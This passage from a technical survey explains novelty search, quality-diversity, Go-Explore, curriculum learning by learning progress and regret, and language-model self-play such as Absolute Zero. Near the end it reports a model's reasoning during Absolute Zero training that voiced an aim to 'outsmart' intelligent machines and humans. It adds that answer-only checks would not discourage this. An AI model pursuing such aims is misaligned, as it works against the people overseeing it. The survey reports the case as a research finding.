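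### The stepping-stone argument

Lehman and Stanley generalize from results like these to ambitious goals, which usually take a series of intermediate discoveries, or stepping stones, to reach. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes these as waypoints that are unknown in advance and may not look more and more like the final solution. If so, a search that scores candidates by their resemblance to the goal will discard some stepping stones, while one that keeps whatever is different is more likely to retain them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score reveals about which way to go.

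The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody knows which discoveries will matter" to "keep whatever is different". A search has limited room, and the open maze had so many different places to stop that keeping them rarely helped. The argument gives good reason to distrust closeness to a distant goal as a guide, but it does not show that novelty will do better. Lehman and Stanley accept this and warn readers against concluding that novelty search is simply the better method.

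The maze result also doesn't show whether the problem is having an objective or reducing it to a single number. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, kept the objective but split it into parts. In their version of the maze, a robot earns reward for each step toward the goal, and the rewards are totaled separately for each region. They then chose parents by lexicase selection, which puts the totals in random order, keeps only the robots that are best on the first, then only those that are best on the second, and so on until one remains. A robot with a poor overall score can still become a parent if it is the best in one region.

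The search failed to solve the maze when the reward was a single total but succeeded when it was split into several, and it then found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, a method described below that maintains variety explicitly. Splitting the reward by time instead of by place worked about as well. Boldi and colleagues also tested a task in which a chess knight must move for as long as possible without revisiting a square, and splitting the objective into 16 or 64 parts beat MAP-Elites there. They did not run pure novelty search, and each result is an average of only ten runs. Still, their work shows that a search can escape deception using only information from the objective, though it does not show that variety is unnecessary, since lexicase selection is known for preserving it.

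Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, had 15 language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, improve solutions to eight tasks such as planning short routes, writing prompts and finding equations that fit data. In each of 30 rounds, the model saw some of the best solutions so far and proposed new ones. The average novelty of a model's proposals did not predict the quality of its final solution. How often the model improved on the best solution so far, even slightly, was a much better predictor. Novelty made such improvements more likely only when the model's proposals stayed close to solutions that already scored well.

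Zhang and colleagues always selected by score and never rewarded novelty, so their experiment did not test novelty search. It does count against the expectation that a more varied search will generally get further. Small refinements may have worked so well for the language models because their training had already given them some information about what a good route or equation looks like, whereas the maze networks started with none.

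### Keeping the best of each kind

The simplest compromise is a weighted sum like the one used with exploration bonuses. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this novelty-augmented optimisation. Every candidate still competes with every other, so a promising but unusual design can lose to a mature one of a different kind. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing candidates only with similar ones.

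Mouret and Clune introduced MAP-Elites, the best-known version. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features. For a robot, the measure might be speed, and the features height and weight. The features define a grid, with one cell for each combination of height and weight. The algorithm fills some cells with random designs, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters a copy of its design, and tests the result. The new design goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower design. A slow, heavy robot therefore survives until a faster one of similar height and weight replaces it.

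Mouret and Clune tested this on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid's features were the networks' wiring cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, the best network from MAP-Elites outperformed the best from an algorithm that selected only for performance, given the same number of tests. They also traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found that it often passed through distant parts of the grid. This is direct evidence for stepping stones, although four lineages are few and Mouret and Clune labelled the data preliminary. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists similar gains in the single best solution for virtual creatures, soft robots and agents with sparse rewards.

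People anchor MAP-Elites in two places, by choosing the performance measure and by choosing the features. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) explains that the performance measure is necessary because diversity alone is not enough when the space has no bounds or when the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired behaviour. *SCOPE* (2026), which evolves the scoring programs that guide a search through combinatorial problems, is stricter and lets candidates compete on novelty only if they have already met a standard of quality. Otherwise, the system could fill up with varied but consistently ineffective programs.

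### Going back to where exploration stopped

Exploration bonuses have another weakness that a better novelty score would not fix. An agent uses up the bonus as it explores. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. Half of the western maze remains unexplored, but the path to it no longer earns a bonus and the agent has probably forgotten the way. They call this detachment. They also describe a related problem, derailment, in which an agent trying to return to a promising place keeps taking random exploratory actions. If the route is long and must be followed precisely, one of those actions is likely to throw the agent off course.

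The Go-Explore algorithm stores the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. It groups similar game screens into cells, in the first version by shrinking each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. It then picks a stored cell, returns to it by reloading a saved game state, takes random actions from there, and saves any new cells. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old record. Finally, it trains a neural network on its best runs so that the network can play without reloading and cope with random disturbances.

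*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports an average score of 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method, and 6,954 in Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. Using human knowledge of the game to define the cells by room, agent position, level and keys held raised the average in Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Including the keys probably helped with the obstacle that stopped the agents using random network distillation, because an agent in a familiar room with an extra key was now in a new cell.

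The comparison is cleaner in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore found ways to do this for all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. Both methods measured novelty with the same cells, so the difference came from how they used it. Go-Explore could also reload saved states, which a physical robot cannot do, although a later variant learns to return to earlier states without reloading them.

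### The best reward for a limited agent

If a reward for novelty can serve a goal better than a reward for the goal itself, designers need some way to decide which reward to give. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed judging a reward by its results. They separate the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, which is an outside measure of how well the agent's life went. For an agent A and a set R of possible rewards, the optimal reward is

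r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward r in an environment drawn from some range, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories. The set R includes the reward that equals fitness, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one on average. Experiments can show how much better it does and what it rewards.

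Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans its moves carefully, but from a faulty model. It assumes that what it can see now is all it needs to know, so it keeps expecting food where it has found food before.

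The researchers searched through rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, it recovers while the bird is away, so the bird never stops exploring.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not done recently) | Average worms eaten |
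|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that earned reward only for eating typically ate one worm and then got stuck. A bird that moved randomly did much better, and the best reward did better still because it led the bird to move through the corridors systematically. That reward gave most of its weight to an intrinsic term, but the researchers chose the weights by counting worms, an externally anchored measure. They also kept some reward for eating, because without it the bird would mostly have ignored a worm in front of it.

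The result depends on the bird's limitations. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for what an agent cannot perceive, remember or learn in its lifetime. In the grid with two food boxes, by contrast, an agent with unlimited time could learn the best behaviour from a reward for food alone. The optimal reward therefore depends on both the agent and the range of environments it faces. If the agent improves, a different reward may become optimal, and finding it requires measuring fitness again over many whole lifetimes.

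## How does a curriculum choose the next task?

The most useful task to practise changes as the learner improves. One-digit addition teaches a beginner a lot and an expert nothing, while nine-digit addition may teach the beginner nothing. A curriculum therefore needs to keep estimating what the learner would gain from each task. The simplest curricula pick tasks from a human-defined space or slightly alter existing tasks, so they do not need a proposer trained to write new problems.

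### Task choice as a bandit problem

To make a curriculum by hand, somebody has to order the tasks by difficulty, decide what score counts as mastery, and keep mixing in easier tasks so that the learner doesn't forget them. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) replaces these decisions with one rule, which is to practise the task on which the learner's score is changing fastest.

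Choosing the task that yields the most learning progress is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a curriculum, each task is a machine and the reward is learning progress on that task. The rewards also change over time, because a task stops yielding progress once the learner has mastered it, and another may start to yield progress only after that.

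The simplest of Matiisen and colleagues' algorithms keeps a number Q for each task, which is a running estimate of recent progress:

1. Set Q to 0 for every task.
2. With probability ε, pick a task at random. Otherwise pick the task with the largest |Q|, the size of Q regardless of its sign.
3. Train the learner on that task and record its score.
4. Compute r, the new score minus the score from the last time the learner practised this task.
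5. Replace the task's Q with αr + (1 − α)Q and return to step 2.

Suppose α and ε are both 0.1, the values used in the experiments. A learner has mastered one-digit addition (Q = 0), is improving at two-digit addition (Q = 0.05) and has never solved a three-digit problem (Q = 0). The algorithm picks two-digit addition, and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Q becomes 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.06. The score then stays flat for seven rounds, and Q shrinks by a tenth each time, to about 0.029. A random pick then returns to one-digit addition, where the score has dropped from 0.98 to 0.68. Its Q becomes −0.03, which is now the largest in absolute value, so the learner goes back to one-digit addition.

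Using |Q| instead of Q brings back tasks that the learner is forgetting, and Matiisen and colleagues found that this change improved almost all their algorithms. One weakness of the method is that the Q of a task such as three-digit addition stays at zero until a random pick catches the first improvement.

In Matiisen and colleagues' main test, an agent had to cross four Minecraft rooms separated by lava and walls. Agents trained only on the four-room maze made no progress, and agents trained on an even mix of easier and harder mazes improved slowly. A bandit curriculum did about as well as a carefully tuned manual one. However, this evidence is weak because it comes from three runs, and the researchers left out some runs in which the agent failed to learn.

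Graves and colleagues used a more elaborate bandit algorithm on 169 tasks, in which a network had to copy a sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times. Training on the hardest task alone failed completely. The best measure of progress tracked how quickly the network's weights were gaining complexity. With this measure, the network learned the hardest task about twice as fast as when it practised all the tasks equally. Several other measures did worse than equal practice, which both research teams found surprisingly hard to beat. Graves and colleagues suggest that equal practice contains a hidden curriculum, because the tasks on which a network is learning fastest also cause the largest changes to its weights. Time spent on the other tasks is mostly wasted but does little to push the network in a wrong direction.

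The way to measure learning progress that takes the least compute is to compare the model's error on one example before and after training on it. Graves and colleagues show that, on average, this equals the true progress on the task plus a term for how much the gradient varies between examples, so it favours tasks with more variable gradients. Measuring the change in error on a different example from the same task removes this bias but adds noise. In their experiments with ordinary training, the biased measure was still the most consistent.

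Choosing whichever task is improving fastest is also short-sighted. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions that together make it the best choice, assuming accurate estimates of progress: all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on performance in the others, and practising one doesn't change what the learner can gain from later practice. But a curriculum is worth having mainly because practice on one task helps with others.

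*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) partly accounts for this by favouring tasks that the learner hasn't mastered but whose prerequisites it has. The method learned decimal addition faster than the learning-progress bandits, but people must specify the prerequisites. Planning the whole sequence would be better still, but it is usually impractical. *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Portelas, Romac and colleagues, 2020) points out that a program choosing tasks typically has a few tens of thousands of steps to learn how to teach, while a robot controller may need tens of millions to learn to control the robot.

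In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) train a program to teach and reward it for the learner's gains on a performance measure that the designers choose. Because these gains add up to the final score minus the starting score, adding them to the program's reward speeds up its learning without changing which way of teaching is best.

### Why a pass rate of one half gives the strongest signal

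The learnability score p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average result is p. A pass lies 1 − p from the average and happens with probability p. A fail lies p from the average and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2.

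The same quantity sets the strength of a group-relative update. If a share p̂ of the attempts in a group pass, then relative to the group's average, each pass scores 1 − p̂ and each fail scores −p̂. The average of the squared scores is p̂(1 − p̂). In the multiplication example, where the calculator passed three attempts in eight, the scores were +5/8 and −3/8, so the average of their squares is 15/64. With eight passes every score is 1 − 1 = 0, and with eight fails every score is 0 − 0 = 0, so a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

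A group of G attempts is useful only if it contains both passes and fails, which happens with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight attempts:

| Pass rate | Learnability | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.08 |

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will therefore learn from it in only about one group in thirteen.

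Some versions of the group-relative update divide the scores by the group's standard deviation, which makes p(1 − p) a less reliable guide to a task's training value. The division makes the average squared score 1 in every mixed group, meaning one with both passes and failures. A single pass among eight attempts then scores about 2.6, while each pass in an evenly split group scores 1. Hard problems still produce fewer mixed groups, but the training signal from each is no weaker.

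An average pass rate can also mislead. If a model always solves half the problems in a pool and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 1/2, but it learns from none of them. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the average learnability of a set of problems is μ(1 − μ) − τ², where μ is their average pass rate and τ² is the variance of the pass rate across problems. In this example both terms are 1/4, so the average learnability is zero. A curriculum therefore has to estimate the pass rate of each problem separately.

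### Training language models on learnable questions

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, built a curriculum for language models directly on this score. At each training step, they drew about four times as many mathematics questions as they needed, let the model attempt each one eight times, and trained it on the questions with the highest p̂(1 − p̂). They tested the method with three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, VinePPO and GRPO) on small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

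| Algorithm and training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps to match the best result without LILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition problems | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, school problems | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, competition problems | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, school problems | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, mixed problems | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

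Counting steps slightly overstates the method's speedup, because each step includes attempts at questions that the model then doesn't train on. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so needing 2.5 times fewer steps made training about twice as fast. With VinePPO, which already samples many attempts per question, the extra attempts took only 50 seconds in 2,000.

The theorem behind LILO gives, under simplifying assumptions, an upper bound on the model's expected improvement that grows in proportion to learnability, p(1 − p). The conference abstract by Foster and colleagues describes a stronger result, a proof that the method maximises expected improvement. The bound limits how much the model can learn in one step from a question with low learnability, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn much from one with high learnability. In one of the experiments, for example,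 a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning still had plenty of questions with high learnability, but training on them barely improved it.

Foster and colleagues also report that better selection did not close the gap between training and test accuracy. On the school problems, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO raised both, but the ratio between them did not change. Learnability measures what the model can still learn from the training pool, and the pool may not represent well what the test requires.

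### Designing levels by regret

Learnability gives no credit to a task that the learner has never solved, even if a better learner could solve it. Researchers who design environments for game-playing agents and robots often use regret instead, which is the score of the best possible policy on a level minus the agent's own score. A level here is one particular layout, such as a maze. The measures differ most on levels where the agent always fails:

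| Level | Best possible pass rate | Agent's pass rate | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A curriculum designer can choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return any policy could achieve. This rules out impossible levels, because no policy could do better on them than the agent does. Choosing levels only because they defeat the agent would soon fill the curriculum with impossible ones. The best possible policy is usually unknown, so the designer has to estimate regret.

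*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method in which a generator designs levels for two agents. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, with the second agent serving as a stand-in for the best policy. The reward is zero when both agents solve a level or both fail it, and highest when only the second agent solves it. As the first agent catches up, the generator has to make harder levels. In unfamiliar environments, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random levels or on levels designed only to defeat them.

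Later methods found levels without training a generator. Prioritised level replay creates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with high estimates. The agent then trains on stored levels, with some preference for ones it hasn't seen lately. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. In theory, if the program measures true regret and this process reaches an equilibrium, the agent ends with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

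In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the two most common estimates. One is the agent's best score so far on a level minus the score it currently predicts for itself. The other averages the amounts by which events turned out better than the agent predicted. Both depend on the agent's predictions of its own performance, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect are poor when the agent can see only part of its surroundings.

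They conclude that the estimates track pass rate instead of regret, and they give two pieces of evidence. The first is weak, because across 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, the best-score estimate correlated only slightly with pass rate and not at all with learnability. The second is much stronger and comes from the levels that prioritised replay and ACCEL had stored during training. Average pass rates on those levels were between 84% and 97%, and average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25, so the agents were spending much of their practice on levels they had already mastered.

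Regret itself worked as a criterion for choosing levels. When Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to levels they knew were solvable and ranked them by failure rate, which is close to true regret, the agent did about as well as one trained on levels chosen by learnability. The same ranking did badly when they included impossible levels.

Their own method runs the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's pass rate on a level. It then trains the agent on these levels, usually alongside new random ones. The levels it kept had an average pass rate of 0.59 and an average learnability of 0.22. The random levels it chose from had an average pass rate of 0.69. A level with that pass rate has a learnability of about 0.21, but the random levels averaged only 0.01 because the agent solved most of them almost every time.

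Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 solvable levels, looking in particular at the levels where each method's agents did worst. Their method had the highest pass rates on those levels, but the methods had similar averages over all levels. Their method works only for tasks with a clear pass or fail, and it needs a simulator fast enough to make thousands of trial runs practical.

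### Evolving environments and agents together

ACCEL's editing step comes from POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer of 2019. POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent that trains on it. From time to time it copies a course whose agent is doing well and alters the copy, for instance by widening a gap or roughening the ground. It keeps the new course only if agents' scores on it fall between a lower and an upper limit, and it favors courses unlike those it already has.

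POET also tests agents on one another's courses. If an agent from another course does better than the current one, it takes over the course and continues training there. This applies the stepping-stone argument, since the new agent may bring a skill that the previous one would never have found on its own course.

POET produces a collection of specialists. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) contrasts this with ACCEL, which evolves the levels but trains one agent to handle all of them. Training a single agent takes much less computing power, and nobody has to choose a specialist for an unfamiliar course. POET's limits on scores also require knowing what counts as a good score in a particular game, while regret doesn't require this knowledge. But a population can keep an unusual skill in reserve more easily than a single agent can.

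### Tasks that are learnable and worthless

All these methods measure whether the learner could improve at a task, not whether the improvement would be worthwhile. Foster and colleagues give an extreme example for learnability, in which the model has to guess the result of a coin toss. Its pass rate stays at one half, so the question always gets the highest score. Selecting tasks by learning progress would eventually exclude the coin toss, but not a task that the learner can master and has no reason to learn. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that spends its time arranging silverware in slightly different patterns, and keeps making progress because there is always a new pattern to learn.

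OMNI asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting. The paper argues that every formula for interestingness so far has failed once a system optimised it, while a language model has learned a sense of what people care about from the text they write. OMNI first weights each task by learning progress. It then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, asks which others are interesting, and multiplies the weights of the tasks it judges boring by 0.001.

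The main test used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, without its survival element. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 boring versions of them with a number attached, such as collecting five pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. Each method had ten runs, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

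| | Equal practice | Learning progress | Learning progress and interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |

Choosing tasks by learning progress was enough to avoid the impossible ones, which explains most of its lead over practising all tasks equally. Adding the language model helped the agent avoid near-duplicate tasks. With the language model, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect wood already has most of the skill it needs to collect five pieces.

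The experiment is a good test of whether a language model can recognise repetition, but it gives only limited evidence about whether the model can recognise value. The researchers decided which tasks were interesting, and GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter built from their labels. In this task set, a rule that skipped any task differing from another only by a number would have excluded the same tasks.

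A further experiment in a simulated kitchen was closer to the real problem because the possible tasks were unlimited. GPT-4 suggested new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. With this method the agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 for learning progress and none for equal practice. But the other two methods drew tasks at random, and most of those were too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting things that could be done in a kitchen.

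### Does a sense of what is interesting count as an anchor?

GPT-3's judgement in Crafter is an external anchor under the hidden-outside test, because the agent was a small network that began with no knowledge of human interests and its training could not alter GPT-3. The frozen judge in J-Zero was intrinsic because it started as a copy of the model it was judging. So the same language model could be an external anchor for a game-playing agent but part of the system when it chooses its own tasks.

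GPT-3's judgement is a weaker anchor than a calculator. A calculator's result is right or wrong, whereas GPT-3 only estimates what people would say, and nothing in the training corrects a mistaken estimate. In Crafter, a mistake could waste practice but not reward a false success, because the game still determined whether the agent had completed a task. In the kitchen, GPT-4's code decided what counted as success, so an error there could have taught the agent the wrong thing. Neither experiment trained a proposer to write tasks that the language model would approve. A proposer trained that way might learn to write tasks that merely sound interesting, which is the failure Zhang and colleagues describe in earlier formulas.

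A stricter approach measures a task's worth by its contribution to a goal that people have chosen. Before training the agent, Pappalardo and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of 256 goals in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter, and asked it which goals would help with which others. Their curriculum favours goals that the agent is improving at and that, according to the language model, lead toward the target. It also includes some practice on goals that the agent seems ready for but has not yet achieved.

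With a single target, the average success rate after about 1.5 billion steps was 44% for reaching the dungeon, 17% for holding 64 pieces of wood and 79% for placing a furnace. A curriculum based on learning progress alone reached 2%, 0% and 0%. This was a hard test for learning progress because only the target carried any weight, so until the agent made some progress on it, the curriculum had no basis for choosing among the other 255 goals.

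When all 256 goals counted equally, the language model's advice sped up early learning slightly, but the two curricula performed equally well by the end. The advice made a lasting difference only for agents that could reuse skills learned for one goal while pursuing another. Those agents averaged a 31.3% success rate with the advice and 25.5% without it.

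## How do self-play systems make their own problems and grade the answers?

Most of the curricula described so far choose among tasks supplied by people or a simple generator. A self-play system makes its own training problems, so it cannot run out of them, but it still needs a way to determine which answers are right.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns by playing against itself under rules supplied from outside. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games and no advice on strategy. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights.

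For each position the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. AlphaZero then searches ahead from the position, concentrating on moves that look good and that it has not yet tried often. The search produces a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

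l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term brings the prediction closer to the actual result z, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the probabilities π found by the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Only z is an external grade, because π comes from the system's own search, although that search also depends on the rules.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, by 60 games to 40 at Go.

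AlphaZero needs no special reward for choosing suitable tasks, because its opponent uses the same network and so is always about as strong as the player. The earlier AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far, and switched only if the new one won 55% of the games. AlphaZero drops this test and always continues from the latest network.

Board games suit self-play unusually well. Every legal position is a valid problem, the rules determine the result without error, and winning is what the designers want. A model that writes mathematics problems, however, can write one that has no answer or that nobody would benefit from solving.

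### Alice and Bob

Outside competitive games there is usually no opponent to beat. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had one player set tasks for the other instead. Two networks, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while, perhaps opening a door and switching on a light, and then stops. Bob has to undo what Alice did or, in environments that can restart, repeat it. Their rewards are

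R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B is whatever remained of the episode when Alice stopped.

Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice and Bob both take 5 steps, Alice earns nothing. If Bob takes 12 steps instead, Alice earns 7. If Bob fails, t_B is 75 and Alice earns 70. But if Alice takes 30 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 50 and Alice earns only 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet complete.

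By doing the task first, Alice also shows that it is possible, at least when Bob has to repeat it. When Bob has to undo it, the method needs an environment where actions are nearly reversible. The second agent in PAIRED has a similar function, since the generator earns reward only for levels that this agent can solve.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues consider a small, deterministic environment with varied starting points, where training has reached a point at which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. They argue that Alice must then be earning zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve by copying Alice's route. Bob must also know the fastest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could earn a positive reward by setting a route on which Bob was slow. The argument doesn't show how long training takes to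 reach this point, and its assumptions don't cover the neural networks used in the larger experiments.

In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob early in training but later held Bob back, because it never set long journeys. A trained Alice set increasingly long journeys, and Bob eventually did as well as an agent with a count-based exploration bonus. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, self-play greatly reduced the number of attempts Bob needed at the real task of reaching a flag. The researchers did not count self-play episodes as attempts, so the result shows that Bob needed fewer external rewards, but not necessarily less total practice.

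The paper calls both players' rewards internal. They are intrinsic under this report's convention for recorded observations, but the environment constrains them heavily because Bob has to actually close the door. The flag provides a separate, externally anchored reward.

### Absolute Zero

In language-model self-play, a program executor can take the place of the referee. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. Each task comes from a triplet consisting of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to supply the rest:

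- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes a program that also works on hidden pairs.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The proposer sees several earlier triplets and writes a different program and input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
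2. The executor runs the program. The task enters the pool only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky software packages, and returns the same output twice.
3. The solver attempts the task, and the executor checks the answer. In abduction, any input that produces the right output passes, even if it differs from the proposer's.
4. Both roles receive their rewards, and the algorithm updates the model. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type.

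If r̄ is the solver's pass rate, the proposer earns

r_propose = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails the executor's checks counts as badly formatted.

The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0 for none. Very hard tasks are therefore risky to propose, because the solver may fail every attempt. If the true pass rate is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. Learnability peaks on easier tasks, at a pass rate of one half.

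The researchers supplied only one triplet, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the models had already trained on large amounts of human text and code. The table gives average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests before and after self-play. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
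| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the models practised only on programs. The 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

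That comparison mixes different starting models. Among models that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on 57,000 human-written problems scored 48.6, and Absolute Zero scored 46.8. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 46.7. Self-play may therefore have brought out mathematical ability that the starting models already had but did not reliably show, though it did so without using anyone's problems or answers.

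The executor seems to matter more than the proposer's reward. Training only the solver lowered the 7B model's overall score by just 1.4 points, to 45.4. Giving the proposer a fixed prompt instead of showing it earlier triplets lowered the score by 3 points, as did removing induction tasks. These are small differences between single configurations on one model, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from a varied supply of checkable tasks.

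During the Llama run, the model sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, in one example writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A few odd passages from a weak model are poor evidence of a lasting goal, but the executor checks only final answers, so training would not discourage such reasoning when the answer was correct.

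Other outside software can replace the executor. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses mathematical optimisation software to check answers to optimisation problems. The trained model averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks. The average was 69.1% without training in the solver role and 68.0% with a simple right-or-wrong reward for that role, so using a more detailed reward from the outside check raised the average by 13.6 percentage points.

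### R-Zero

Many problems have answers that can't be checked by running code. For these, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) therefore calls R-Zero "ungrounded" self-play and Absolute Zero, which does check answers by running code, "grounded".

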